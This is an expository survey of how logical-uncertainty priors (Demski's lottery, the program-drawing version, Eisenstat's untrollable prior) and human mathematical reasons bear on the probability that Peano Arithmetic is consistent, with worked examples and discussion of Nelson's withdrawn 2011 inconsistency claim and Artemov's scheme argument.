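Demski's own language avoids this problem because it has an unlimited stock of extra predicate and function symbols. Stephen Kleene showed in 1952 that, with extra predicate symbols, a single sentence K can imply every axiom of PA without implying any arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove. Roughly, K uses one new symbol for truth, states how the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts, and adds that every induction axiom is true. The lottery may draw K first, so P(PA) is positive. K neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so K ∧ Con(PA) and K ∧ ¬Con(PA) are both consistent, and each may also be drawn first. P(PA+Con(PA)|PA) therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1 in this language.

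Conditioning on PA can give a different value from starting the lottery with PA's axioms. Suppose, for example, that the only sentences are A, ¬A, C, ¬C and A → C, all equally likely. If we start with A in the theory, C gets 2/3. If we start with an empty theory and then condition on A, C gets 37/53, or about 0.70, because the order of the draws affects how often A ends up in the theory.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

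Demski mentioned in 2012 that a program could generate the random sentences, but thought this unnecessarily complicated. Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant later developed a version that draws programs, and Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, set it out formally. It starts from a theory T, such as PA, and repeats three steps:

1. Feed an endless string of random bits to a universal machine.
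2. Read the machine's output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite.
3. Add the whole list to the theory if the result is consistent. Otherwise discard the whole list.

A k-bit program that prints one sentence has probability 2^−k of being drawn first, so that sentence has at least this probability if T does not refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues state this bound for single sentences, but the same argument works for infinite theories. If T is pure logic and a k-bit program prints the axioms of PA+Con(PA), then P(PA+Con(PA)) ≥ 2^−k, and a similar bound holds for PA+¬Con(PA). The program version therefore gives every consistent computably enumerable theory positive probability without any extra symbols, and P(PA+Con(PA)|PA) again lies strictly between 0 and 1.

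The prior can be approximated even when the lists are infinite, because any contradiction in an infinite list follows from finitely many of its sentences. At stage n, the approximation takes 2^n random strings, runs the machine on each for 2^n steps, and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2^n.

In these approximations, if a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems of T, the stage-n estimate for the nth theorem tends to 1, even if the proofs are extremely long. Nobody has proved this for the 2012 version. With PA as T, the bounded statements Con(PA)(1), Con(PA)(2) and so on form such a sequence. So do Con(PA)(2), Con(PA)(2²), Con(PA)(2^(2²)) and so on, where exhaustive searches soon become impossible. The estimates tend to 1 because the lottery eventually draws a program that prints the whole sequence, and no consistent set of sentences can contradict any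 theorem in it.

*Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains why the argument fails for single sentences. The 2012 lottery can draw "not every sentence that this program prints is true", which then excludes "every sentence that this program prints is true". In the program version, the denial does not exclude the program, because it does not contradict any finite part of the program's list. The theory then contains every printed sentence together with the claim that one of them is false, and in its models the false sentence is at a nonstandard position in the list.

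In the same way, a program that prints every instance of Con(PA) can enter a theory that already contains ¬Con(PA).

Whether we add axioms or condition matters here too. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argued that the program version cannot learn that a coin lands on one side 30% of the time. Programs that make no predictions about the early tosses are less likely to be ruled out than programs that predict them all, so they eventually dominate. *Modified Demski Prior Problem* limits this argument to the case where we add the toss results as axioms. If we condition on the results instead, later draws have to fill in the tosses that a program skipped, so programs that skip tosses lose weight about as fast as the others.

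### Can simplicity favour Con(PA)?

An obvious complaint about both versions is that simplicity gives no reason to prefer Con(PA) to its negation. The toy calculation confirms this for sentences, and the same problem arises for programs. We could choose a universal machine that prints ¬Con(PA) unless its input begins with seven zeros, in which case it behaves normally. With PA as the starting theory, Con(PA) then has a probability of at most 1/128. If the machine printed Con(PA) instead, it would still be universal, but the probability would be at least 127/128.

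The best reply is that simplicity distinguishes between patterns, even if it cannot distinguish between a sentence and its negation. Consider the theories PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, where each theory after the first adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits prints the axioms of their union, PA_ω. The product of all the values pₙ = P(Con(PAₙ)|PAₙ) is then at least 2^−1000. Every pₙ of 1/2 or less at least halves the product, so at most 1,000 of these infinitely many values can be that low. A program that makes the consistency statements true up to step N and false from there must specify N, which takes many bits for most large N. The hypothesis that they are all true is therefore simpler than almost all of these alternatives.

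But N = 0 takes hardly any bits to specify, and this rival makes Con(PA) false. The reply therefore justifies confidence in most of the later consistency statements, given the earlier ones, but it gives the least support to the first, Con(PA).

Con(PA) may also gain probability because set theory implies it without mentioning it, whereas the familiar theories that imply ¬Con(PA) do so because someone deliberately added that sentence, or one like it, as an axiom. If theories like set theory carry enough weight, they could raise the probability of Con(PA) well above 1/2. But no one has calculated their weight, which would again depend on the choice of machine. For now, the complaint still holds that neither version gives a reason, independent of notation, for mathematicians' confidence in Con(PA).

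### The four questions

| | Drawing sentences (2012) | Drawing programs (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Con(PA), given PA | Strictly between 0 and 1 if PA has positive probability; depends on the grammar | Strictly between 0 and 1; depends on the universal machine |
| Positive probability for PA | Yes with extra predicate symbols; unproved in the language of arithmetic alone | Yes |
| Computability | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
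| Learning from bounded instances | None in the limit once Q is certain | None in the limit once Q is certain |

Demski acknowledges that observing more instances of a universal sentence does not make its probability approach 1 under his prior, and notes that this fits the semantics of first-order logic. Approximations to the prior are less restricted, because at any stage they have not found most proofs. He expects the probability an approximation assigns to a universal sentence to tend to rise as it confirms instances, but adds that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation.

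## Bayesian updating on proofs: whether P(Con(PA)) settles

Demski's prior is only limit-computable, so a reasoner with finite resources has to use approximations to it, and these do not change according to Bayes' theorem. An alternative is to start with a computable prior and revise it only by conditioning on theorems as they are proved. Such a prior cannot be coherent over PA, but it can respect propositional logic, because truth tables decide which sentences contradict each other propositionally. Propositional logic treats a sentence that begins with a quantifier as a single unit, so the prior may give "for every x, x = x" and "for every y, y = y" different probabilities until their equivalence is proved.

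Suppose a proof of every theorem of PA eventually arrives. Each theorem ends at probability 1 and each refutable sentence at 0. No proof or refutation of Con(PA) ever arrives, but its probability keeps changing because new theorems connect it with other sentences. These changes may or may not die down.

### Manipulation by true theorems

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that they need not. Someone who chooses which theorems to show next can push the probability of an undecided sentence up and down forever without ever showing anything false. Demski calls a reasoner with this weakness trollable. The version of the result that covers Con(PA), which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the prior P:

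- A program can compute P.
- P is coherent with respect to propositional logic.
- P gives every theorem of PA positive probability.

The proof starts with the lemma that if P(A) is above 0, some theorem t has P(t|A) ≤ 1/2. Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given A. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given A. A program could then separate all the theorems from all the refutable sentences by comparing P(s|A) with 1/2. No program can do this, even if it may put undecidable sentences in either group.

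The manipulator now shows the reasoner the sentence A → t, which is a theorem because t is one. This rules out the case where A is true and t is false and leaves the cases where A is false untouched, so the odds of A are multiplied by P(t|A) and fall by at least half. Demski compares this with learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. The axiom becomes less plausible because this consequence is implausible.

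For Con(PA), the consequence can be entirely irrelevant. Let t state, correctly, that a certain remote digit of π is odd. A reasoner who has not calculated the digit gives t probability 0.5 whether or not Con(PA) holds, and gives Con(PA) 0.8. The manipulator shows Con(PA) → t:

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) true, digit odd | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| Con(PA) true, digit even | 0.4 | 0 |
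| Con(PA) false | 0.2 | 0.333 |

The odds of Con(PA) fall from 4:1 to 2:1. Ten such pushes, each with a new digit, lower its probability to about 0.004. To raise the probability, the manipulator shows ¬Con(PA) → u, where u is a theorem that the reasoner finds doubtful given ¬Con(PA). Twenty of these pushes then raise it above 0.999. The three assumptions still hold after each update, so by the lemma there is always another theorem to use.

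If the reasoner then learns t, the effect of the first push disappears. The cases where the digit is odd had probability 0.4 with Con(PA) and 0.1 without it, so the probability of Con(PA) returns to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The manipulator exploits the delay between the proof of Con(PA) → t and the proof of t, and can always create another delay like it.

The manipulator doesn't need to look for doubtful theorems. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski's follow-up, considers someone who goes through all theorems t₁, t₂, ... in turn and shows A → tᵢ for each. After n steps, the odds of A have been multiplied by P(t₁ ∧ ... ∧ tₙ|A). If this number levelled off above 0, then after conditioning on enough theorems, every remaining one would have a probability of at least 0.9 given A, and every refutable sentence at most 0.1. A program could again separate the two groups, which is impossible. So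 the number tends to 0, and P(A) with it. A simple program can therefore manipulate a reasoner with far more computing power, even if the reasoner expects each implication before it arrives.

The same argument shows that the joint probability of all the theorems of PA is 0. The reasoner therefore cannot condition on all of them at once, and has to take a limit that may depend on the order in which it conditions on them. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* reaches a similar conclusion about priors built from randomly chosen programs.

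Demski's main theorem concerns a different reasoner, who conditions on "t is provable" and trusts PA's proofs, accepting □p → p for every sentence p. Con(PA) is one instance of □p → p, so it has probability 1 from the start and no manipulator can move it. Many other undecided sentences remain open to manipulation. For Con(PA), this approach is much like adding it as an axiom, because the designer builds in the trust in PA's proofs.

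The same pushes also work on a sentence that PA decides, until the reasoner sees its proof or refutation. The reasoner can be badly wrong until then, which matters even if opinions about undecidable sentences do not. Demski worries less about a malicious outsider than about the reasoner's own search for proofs, which might happen to follow a misleading order.

Giving up conditioning would avoid the problem. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues converge without revising their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Demski had insisted on conditioning because he wanted a reasoner to respond to a proof as its earlier self would endorse. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he concludes that this reason is weaker than he had thought. You can trust your future probabilities without being able to predict what they will be after a given proof, and in that case they need not equal your present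 conditional probabilities.

### Eisenstat's prior

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore the source of its information. If a friend shows you only red balls from a pit, your conclusion should depend on whether she picked them at random. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes the source into account in a very simple way, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes it.

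The prior is Demski's lottery over sentences with two changes. First, the lottery discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic. Second, the sequence of draws represents a sequence of announcements. When a theorem t is the nth announcement, the reasoner conditions on "the nth announced sentence is t" instead of on t alone. The lottery then continues from the sentences announced so far, and P(φ) is the chance that φ appears in the sequence. A program can calculate P(φ) to any desired accuracy because it can work out how many draws make it almost certain that φ or ¬φ has appeared.

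Let μ(φ) be the chance of φ in a single draw, before any discarding. Every sentence has some positive weight μ. If the announcements so far have not ruled out φ, the next sentence kept is φ with probability at least μ(φ), since discarding other sentences can only improve its chances. The same holds for ¬φ. So, as long as φ is undecided,

μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ).

Neither bound depends on what the reasoner has heard, so no choice of theorems can drive P(φ) to 0 or 1.

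Suppose the manipulator announces Con(PA) → t. Drawing ¬t now rules out Con(PA), so Con(PA) has one more rival in the lottery. Further implications add more rivals, but the weights of all the sentences sum to 1, so the rivals can never outweigh Con(PA) by more than a fixed factor. Ordinary conditioning has no such bound, because each new implication multiplies the odds again.

The reasoner is protected because it takes into account when each theorem was announced. Eisenstat's P(φ) meets all three of Demski's assumptions, so a reasoner who started with the same probabilities but conditioned only on each theorem's truth would be as easy to manipulate as before.

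### Why the values converge

The bounds alone allow the probability to keep moving between them forever, so convergence needs a separate argument. Let φ be a sentence that the announcements never decide, and let ε be a small number.

1. Choose a finite set Φ of sentences that contains φ and leaves out a total weight of less than ε·μ(φ). If μ(φ) is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the sentences outside Φ must weigh less than 0.001 together.
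2. Count every draw, including those the lottery discards. The chance that a sentence outside Φ comes up before φ does is then less than ε. Once φ comes up, the lottery has settled it, because it either keeps φ or has already ruled it out.
3. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in Φ. Announcements can rule out some of these combinations but can never bring one back, so after some stage N they rule out no more.
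4. Compare two lotteries that start from different stages after N, and feed them the same draws. They treat every sentence in Φ alike, so they settle φ the same way unless an outside sentence comes up first. Their probabilities for φ therefore differ by less than ε.

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, P(φ) converges. (The choice of Φ follows a reader's simplification of the original proof.) The order of the announcements does not affect the limit, because the surviving combinations depend only on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears.

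If the reasoner eventually hears every theorem of PA, the limit gives each theorem probability 1. The theorems include all logical truths, so logically equivalent sentences end up with the same probability, and the limit is coherent over PA. The limit is also the assignment that Demski's lottery produces when it starts with PA and uses the same weights. This follows from the argument in the four steps, because a sentence contradicts PA exactly when it contradicts some finite set of PA's theorems by propositional logic.

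### What this guarantees for Con(PA)

Under Eisenstat's prior, P(Con(PA)) settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1. But if the weights fall with length, the lower bound is as tiny as the one for Demski's lottery, and the upper bound is just as close to 1. These bounds are so loose that a manipulator could move the probability from 0.01 to 0.99 and back several times before it converges.

The reasoner also can't tell when its probabilities have stopped moving. If a program could always compute the stage N, it could also compute the limit, which is impossible because no coherent prior over PA is computable.

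A designer could narrow the range by giving Con(PA) and its negation a weight of 0.3 each, which would keep the probability of Con(PA) between 0.3 and 0.7. But a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that for any ε, only finitely many sentences can weigh more than ε, so the probabilities of all the others can still swing between ε and 1 − ε. The commenter finds it unnatural to protect only finitely many members of an infinite family of similar sentences. Con(PA₀), Con(PA₁), Con(PA₂) and so on form such a family, and there is no reason to protect the later ones less than Con(PA).

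Eisenstat's method makes the probability settle, but the limiting value has the same weakness as Demski's lottery. The weights still determine that value, and it depends on how we write Con(PA) and its negation.

### What the prior cannot learn

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski calls Sam's prior "dumb". The prior does not account for simple hidden rules that could explain the observations. If a law makes the announcements fit a pattern, the prior in effect assumes that someone will eventually announce the law itself.

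This assumption is false for Con(PA). The prior gives probability 1 to either Con(PA) or ¬Con(PA) eventually being announced, and P(Con(PA)) is its forecast that Con(PA) will be. But a program that lists the theorems of PA will never announce either sentence. A billion theorems without such an announcement do not lower the probability that one will come, because future draws depend only on the content of the announcements.

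Bounded consistency statements show the same limitation. Suppose a lottery has only four sentences, Con(PA), Con(PA)(n) and their negations, all equally likely. Con(PA) starts with probability 1/2. When the reasoner learns that Con(PA) implies Con(PA)(n), the probability of Con(PA) falls to 3/8, because ¬Con(PA)(n) would now rule it out. When the reasoner then learns Con(PA)(n), ¬Con(PA)(n) is no longer possible, and the probability returns to 1/2. The successful check only cancels the earlier loss, although a mathematician might regard it as support for Con(PA).

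Demski sketches an argument that even a cleverer prior could not both learn patterns and be computable. In the argument, a listener hears statements from a speaker. The listener gives positive probability to every program the speaker might be using to list statements, is certain that the speaker's statements are true, and never gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. One possible program lists the theorems of PA. If the speaker keeps following it, the listener's confidence in it will eventually exceed 50%. Every theorem of PA, including those the speaker has not yet reached, must then have a probability above 50%, and every refutable sentence a probability below 50%. The listener's beliefs would again separate theorems from refutable sentences, so no program can compute them.

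Demski presents this as a theorem or conjecture because he had not worked out all the details. One reader objected that the honesty condition is too strong, since it covers everything the speaker will ever say. The listener could instead trust only what the speaker says within the next thousand steps, a condition a program can handle. Demski agreed that this might work but found it unsatisfying that the listener could then not even consider the possibility of a perfectly honest speaker. The objection seems right about practical reasoning, but the unlimited form of trust is the relevant one for Con(PA), because PA is consistent only if no proof of any length leads to a contradiction.

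### The four questions

| | Conditioning on the truth of theorems | Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Con(PA), given PA | May never settle; depends on the order of proofs | Strictly between 0 and 1; depends on the weights |
| Positive probability for PA | No | No |
| Computability | Computable at every stage | Computable at every stage; the limit is only limit-computable |
| Learning from bounded instances | Possible if the prior links them to Con(PA), but a manipulator can reverse it | No net gain in the four-sentence example |

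The second answer is less of a problem for Eisenstat's prior than one might expect. The ratio that would define P(PA+Con(PA)|PA) is 0/0, but we can replace it with the limit that the reasoner's probability approaches as it updates on PA's theorems one at a time.

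## Human mathematicians and the grounds for believing Con(PA)

Eisenstat's prior gives Con(PA) a stable probability, but that probability depends on how someone weighted the sentences. Mathematicians are more confident in Con(PA) than any such choice of weights can justify, and they have reasons for their confidence. A reason can affect the probability of Con(PA) in two ways. If a statement A implies Con(PA), Con(PA) must be at least as probable as A. And if something is more likely to be observed when PA is consistent than when it is not, observing it raises the probability of Con(PA).

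Mathematicians who doubt PA fear a real contradiction, so for them Con(PA) and "PA is consistent" are the same claim.

### The intended model and the proof in set theory

The most common reason people give is that PA is true of the ordinary numbers. Its truth implies its consistency, so

P(Con(PA)) = P(PA is true) + P(PA is false but consistent) ≥ P(PA is true).

Someone who is 99% confident that PA is true must be at least 99% confident that it is consistent. If they think PA has a 60% chance of being consistent if it is false, their probability for its consistency is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996. A philosopher who doesn't believe in numbers might assign a probability of only 0.2 to PA being true but 0.98 to it being consistent.

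The 0.99 probability has to cover infinitely many axioms at once. This makes sense only because people accept induction as a single principle about numbers rather than judging it formula by formula.

The inequality leaves open whether belief in PA's truth can support belief in its consistency. Heck (2011), in *Consistency of Robinson arithmetic*, suggests that worries about circular consistency proofs may be related to what epistemologists call transmission failure. For example, you see a striped animal in a cage and know that it is a zebra. It follows that it is not a mule disguised as a zebra, but what you saw hardly supports that conclusion, since a disguised mule would look the same. Keith Brian Johnson replied that the puzzle disappears if we speak of probabilities, because if the animal is probably a zebra, it is probably not a disguised mule. Heck doubted that probability had anything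 specific to do with the problem.

A calculation supports Heck. Suppose that before you look, the probability of a zebra is 30%, of a disguised mule 1%, and of an animal without stripes 69%. Seeing stripes raises the probability of a zebra to 97%, but it also raises the probability of a disguised mule to 3%. Johnson's inequality holds before and after, yet the evidence for a zebra has made "not a disguised mule" less probable. Similarly, the axioms of PA might look just as obvious if the shortest contradiction were 10^100 lines long. Gottlob Frege's logical system looked sound to him until Bertrand Russell sent him a contradiction in 1902.

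The proof in set theory makes the argument from truth precise. An axiom of set theory provides the set of natural numbers. Set theory can then define which arithmetical sentences are true of that set, and it proves by induction on the length of derivations that every theorem of PA is among them. To accept Con(PA) on this basis, we need only assume that set theory is consistent, because if a consistent theory containing Q proves a universal sentence, that sentence is true. So Con(PA) is at least as probable as the consistency of set theory. But people who doubt PA usually doubt set theory more, so this lower bound does not raise their confidence.

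### Gentzen's proof

Gentzen's 1936 proof relies on different assumptions. It starts from primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak theory that allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers, which a machine can check for any given number. It then adds one principle about ordinals, which continue the counting sequence beyond the finite numbers: 0, 1, 2, ..., ω, ω+1, ..., ω·2, ..., ω², ..., ω^ω, .... The ordinal ε₀ is the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name, and a machine can tell which of two names stands for the larger ordinal.

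The added principle is that if a property without quantifiers fails for some ordinal below ε₀, there is a least ordinal for which it fails. The proof then has four steps:

1. Assign to each derivation in PA an ordinal below ε₀.
2. Describe a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal.
3. If PA had a derivation of a contradiction, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀.
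4. The added principle rules out such a sequence, so PA is consistent.

Simple cases show why people believe the principle. A descent from ω·2 must first go to some ω+k or to something smaller. Since k is finite, the descent reaches ω or less after at most k more steps. From ω it must drop to a natural number, which leaves finitely many steps. PA can prove each instance of the principle, that descents end below a given tower, but again it cannot prove the universal claim that they end below every tower.

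Gentzen's system is neither weaker nor stronger than PA in what it proves. It proves Con(PA), which PA cannot do, but it does not prove induction for formulas with arbitrary quantifiers, which PA has as axioms. The mathematical physicist Baez (2011), in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, explains that this matters because, in a sense, nothing is gained by proving a theory consistent from a theory that contains it. Gentzen's system is still stronger when the two are compared by interpretability, because PA can be interpreted in it but not the reverse.

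How much Gentzen's proof raises a person's confidence in Con(PA) depends on how closely their doubts about PA are connected to their doubts about the system Gentzen used. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.9 to the consistency of each system and treats the two as independent. The proof rules out the case in which Gentzen's system is consistent and PA is not, which had probability 0.09, so the probability of Con(PA) rises to 0.90/0.91, or about 0.99. If the person instead thinks that the systems are either both consistent or both inconsistent, that case already had probability 0, and the probability of Con(PA) stays at 0.9.

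People disagree about how far to trust the principle. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes the view of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians, that the certainty of such reasoning is "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician". Bourbaki still thought that similar proofs for stronger theories would be important progress. Gaisi Takeuti's work later led to such a proof for the theory of real numbers, and Toshiyasu Arai found one for a substantial part of set theory.

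### The record without a contradiction

Mathematicians have used induction for centuries, and nobody has derived a contradiction from PA. By Bayes' theorem, how strongly this record supports Con(PA) depends on how likely we would have been to miss a contradiction if there were one. To raise the probability of Con(PA) from 50% to 99% on this record alone, we would have to put that chance at about 1%.

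But no computable function of a theory's size limits the length of its shortest contradiction. Some inconsistent theories have short axioms, but their shortest contradictions are too long for anyone to write down. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that PA is consistent and thinks that, if it is inconsistent, there is an even chance that its shortest contradiction is too long for anyone to find. However long mathematicians go without finding a contradiction, that person's confidence can never exceed 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

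The record is also selective. Mathematicians abandon axioms that lead to contradictions, as they did after Russell's paradox, so the axioms we now use will be ones with no known contradiction. And most ordinary number theory applies induction to fairly simple formulas, so it hardly tests the more complex induction axioms.

The usual reply is that theories with remote contradictions are artificial and have to be built for the purpose, whereas Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system within a decade of its publication. This is a reasonable argument that we are unlikely to have missed a contradiction in PA, but it relies on a judgement about which theories are natural.

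A 2014 report by Paul Christiano treats such evidence more generally. According to the abstract MIRI published, he proposes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. The algorithm relaxes the requirement of logical consistency to suit reasoners with limited computing power. In this framework, mathematical theories act as hidden structure that constrains what we observe, so physical observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. For example, if calculators and computer programs keep behaving as PA predicts, PA becomes more credible as the structure behind them.

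For Con(PA), this kind of evidence has the same limits as the record. It also counts only for a reasoner that has not yet done the calculations. Approaches that tolerate incomplete deduction, such as Christiano's, allow for such a reasoner.

### Edward Nelson's claim in 2011

In 2010 the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky said in a lecture that he seriously suspected someone might one day find an inconsistency in PA. About a year later, as *The Consistency of Arithmetic* recounts, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found one, and that it affected even a small fragment of PRA.

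Nelson had doubted induction for decades. Baez quotes his example of a typewriter with 80 symbols and a sheet of paper with 5,000 spaces, which allow 80^5000 possible pages. Nelson thought there might be no such number. He also pointed out that, for each numeral d, PA proves that no contradiction follows from proofs with formulas of complexity up to d, but PA does not prove the general statement that this holds for every number. In his view, the belief that every number has a numeral already assumes a completed infinity.

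His attempted proof adapted Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz's argument for the second incompleteness theorem. The complexity K(x) of a number x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin had shown that for every consistent theory T there is a number ℓ such that T never proves K(x) > ℓ for any x. Otherwise a short program could search for the first such proof and print its x, so the complexity of x would be at most ℓ.

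Kritchman and Raz consider the numbers from 0 to 2^(ℓ+1). At least one has complexity above ℓ, because there are not enough programs of length up to ℓ to print them all. If only one were that complex, T could run the short programs until they had printed all the others, and so prove that the remaining number is complex. By Chaitin's theorem, T cannot prove this if it is consistent, so at least two of the numbers are complex. The same reasoning rules out exactly two, exactly three and so on, until there are more complex numbers than numbers in the range. A consistent theory that could prove its own consistency could carry out this argument to its absurd conclusion. Nelson hoped to carry it out without assuming that a theory can prove its own consistency, through a series of restricted theories, each able to prove the consistency of the one before.

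In the discussion below Baez's post, Terence Tao replied that ℓ depends on the theory. A program that checks proofs in a restricted theory has to contain the restriction, which can make it longer than a checker for the full theory. The argument needs more than 2^ℓ restrictions, so some take more than ℓ bits to describe, and Chaitin's theorem no longer applies with the same ℓ. Nelson at first disagreed, saying he was working in one fixed theory with one checker. Tao answered that such a checker might find a proof that violates the restriction, in which case a contradiction follows only if the full theory is consistent.

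Daniel Tausk found the same error independently. On 1 October 2011, four days after Baez's post, Nelson (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, thanked both men, withdrew his claim and wrote, "The consistency of P [his name for PA] remains an open problem." The next day, Friedman (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, asked how an incorrect proof could have passed a computer verifier. Nelson explained that the outline had only been a plan for future work. Raatikainen (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, was not fully convinced that Tao and Tausk had found the true flaw, because some of their statements about Chaitin's theorem seemed false to him.

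A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, contains some of the probabilities people gave at the time. One participant estimated the chance that someone would find a contradiction in PA during their lifetime:

| Event | Stated probability | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 5% | |
| Nelson's announcement | 40% | × 12.7 |
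| Tao's objection | 5% | ÷ 12.7 |
| Nelson's first reply to Tao | 10% | × 2.1 |

These are informal guesses, and the participant who made them warned readers not to take them too seriously, but they follow the pattern of a Bayesian update. The participant treated the announcement as about 13 times more likely if PA was inconsistent than if it was consistent, and Tao's objection cancelled the effect. Someone who had started at 0.1% and updated by the same factor would have risen only to about 1.3%. Another participant put the chance that Nelson's proof was right at about 0.5% and offered to bet $100 against $1.

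After the withdrawal, one participant put the probability that PA is consistent at 0.995 and the probability that set theory is consistent at 0.99, roughly the same as before. They reasoned that a determined expert's failure to find a contradiction is some evidence that there is none. The effect should be tiny. If Nelson had a 1% chance of finding an existing contradiction, his failure would raise 0.995 only to 0.99505.

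### Artemov's proof of consistency as a scheme

Nelson distrusted PA because of the gap between numerals and numbers, while Artemov (2020), in *The Provability of Consistency*, uses the same gap to argue that PA can prove its own consistency. Artemov starts from David Hilbert's notion of consistency, that no finite derivation ends in a contradiction. In a nonstandard model, the quantifier in Con(PA) also ranges over elements that code no finite derivation. Artemov therefore represents consistency by a scheme, the infinite list of all instances of Con(PA).

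PA proves each sentence in the list separately, but Artemov asks for more. A proof of a scheme consists of a selector, a simple computable function s that produces a PA-proof of the nth sentence for each n, and a verifier, a single PA-proof that s always succeeds. As *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) notes, such a pair is finite and a program can check it. For consistency, the selector works as follows:

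1. Given a derivation, find a limit on the complexity of its formulas.
2. Take the formula that defines truth for sentences within that limit.
3. Prove line by line that everything in the derivation is true in this sense.
4. Prove that 0=1 is not, so it does not occur in the derivation.

Logicians already accept proofs of this kind elsewhere. Complete induction, which lets one assume that a property holds for all smaller numbers when proving it for a given number, is also a scheme in PA, with one sentence for each formula. The textbook argument for complete induction shows how to prove each of these sentences.

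This does not contradict Gödel's theorem. PA proves "for every x, PA proves that x does not code a proof of 0=1", but it cannot prove Con(PA), which is the same statement without the words "PA proves that". Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that Con(PA) is strictly stronger over PA than consistency, since adding the scheme to PA yields no new theorems.

One objection is that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including any statement of its own consistency. Artemov replies that the proof consists of an ordinary mathematical argument that PA is consistent and a formal version inside PA, which serves only to check that the argument uses no outside assumptions. He adds that we can check a single finite certificate instead of trusting infinitely many derivations.

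The certificate would pass the check whether or not PA was consistent. The claim it proves, that the selector succeeds for every x, is itself universal, so we can rely on it only if we already trust PA's universal theorems. Artemov also describes a trivial selector. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0=1. If not, it writes out the calculation to show that n codes no such proof. If so, it derives the same conclusion from the contradiction. PA can verify that this always works. Artemov agrees that the trivial selector proves the scheme but says that it is not a proof of consistency, and that telling the difference requires mathematical judgement.

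Even his preferred selector does not separate good theories from bad ones. It also works for PA+¬Con(PA), since that theory can prove its own axioms true at each level of complexity. So PA+¬Con(PA) proves its own consistency as a scheme and also proves that it is inconsistent.

Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA cannot prove the consistency scheme for PA₁, which is PA+Con(PA), in this way. A contradiction in PA₁ amounts to a PA-proof of ¬Con(PA). Suppose PA could prove "for every x, PA proves that x does not code a proof of ¬Con(PA)". If some x did code such a proof, PA would also prove by calculation that it does, so PA would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA would prove that Con(PA) implies Con(PA₁), which it does not. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that PA can still prove the consistency schemes of infinitely many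 other true extensions of PA.

Artemov's argument changes what we are assessing and gives no reason to revise P(Con(PA)). Every coherent assignment over PA gives probability 1 to each sentence in the scheme, whatever probability it gives Con(PA). For mathematicians who are talking only about the ordinary natural numbers, the scheme is true exactly when Con(PA) is, and the informal argument supports both. But that argument uses induction for formulas of every complexity, so it should not persuade someone like Nelson. Artemov's argument should affect only people who thought Gödel's theorem was a reason to doubt PA.

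### Does accepting PA commit one to Con(PA)?

Feferman studied principles that express trust in a theory's proofs. The local reflection principle for PA consists of all sentences of the form "if PA proves A, then A". Under the uniform principle, for any formula φ, if PA proves φ(n) for every number n, then φ holds of every number. Con(PA) follows from either principle. Feferman thought that anyone who accepts a theory's concepts and axioms should also accept such principles, even though the theory does not prove them.

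Later philosophers have tried to explain why. Leon Horsten argues that people who reflect on their own acceptance of PA can become warranted in believing that it is consistent, without a proof or other evidence. Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza divide the commitments that come with accepting PA into two parts. Everyone who accepts PA is committed to a fixed core, which includes the claim that PA's axioms are true. Whether they are also committed to reflection principles depends on why they accept PA. The core alone does not yield Con(PA), because the step from true axioms to true theorems requires induction for statements about truth.

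Mateusz Łełyk and Nicolai instead give axioms for commitment itself. Roughly, according to one of them, if you accept a theory and can see that it proves every instance of a formula, you are committed to the universal sentence. Commitment to Con(PA) follows at once, since it is easy to show that PA proves every instance. Even Artemov's trivial selector is enough to show this, so the commitment to Con(PA) comes entirely from the new axiom.

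Walter Dean objects that a person can coherently accept a theory for reasons that don't support anything beyond it. His clearest case is finitists who accept PRA. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed that adding the uniform reflection principle for PRA to PRA yields all of PA. If accepting a theory committed a person to its reflection principle, finitists would have to accept induction for all formulas, which they reject. Daniel Isaacson holds a similar view about PA itself. He thinks its theorems are the truths we can recognise from our understanding of the numbers alone, and that Con(PA) requires further ideas. A strict formalist, who treats PA as a game with symbols, is not committed to its truth.

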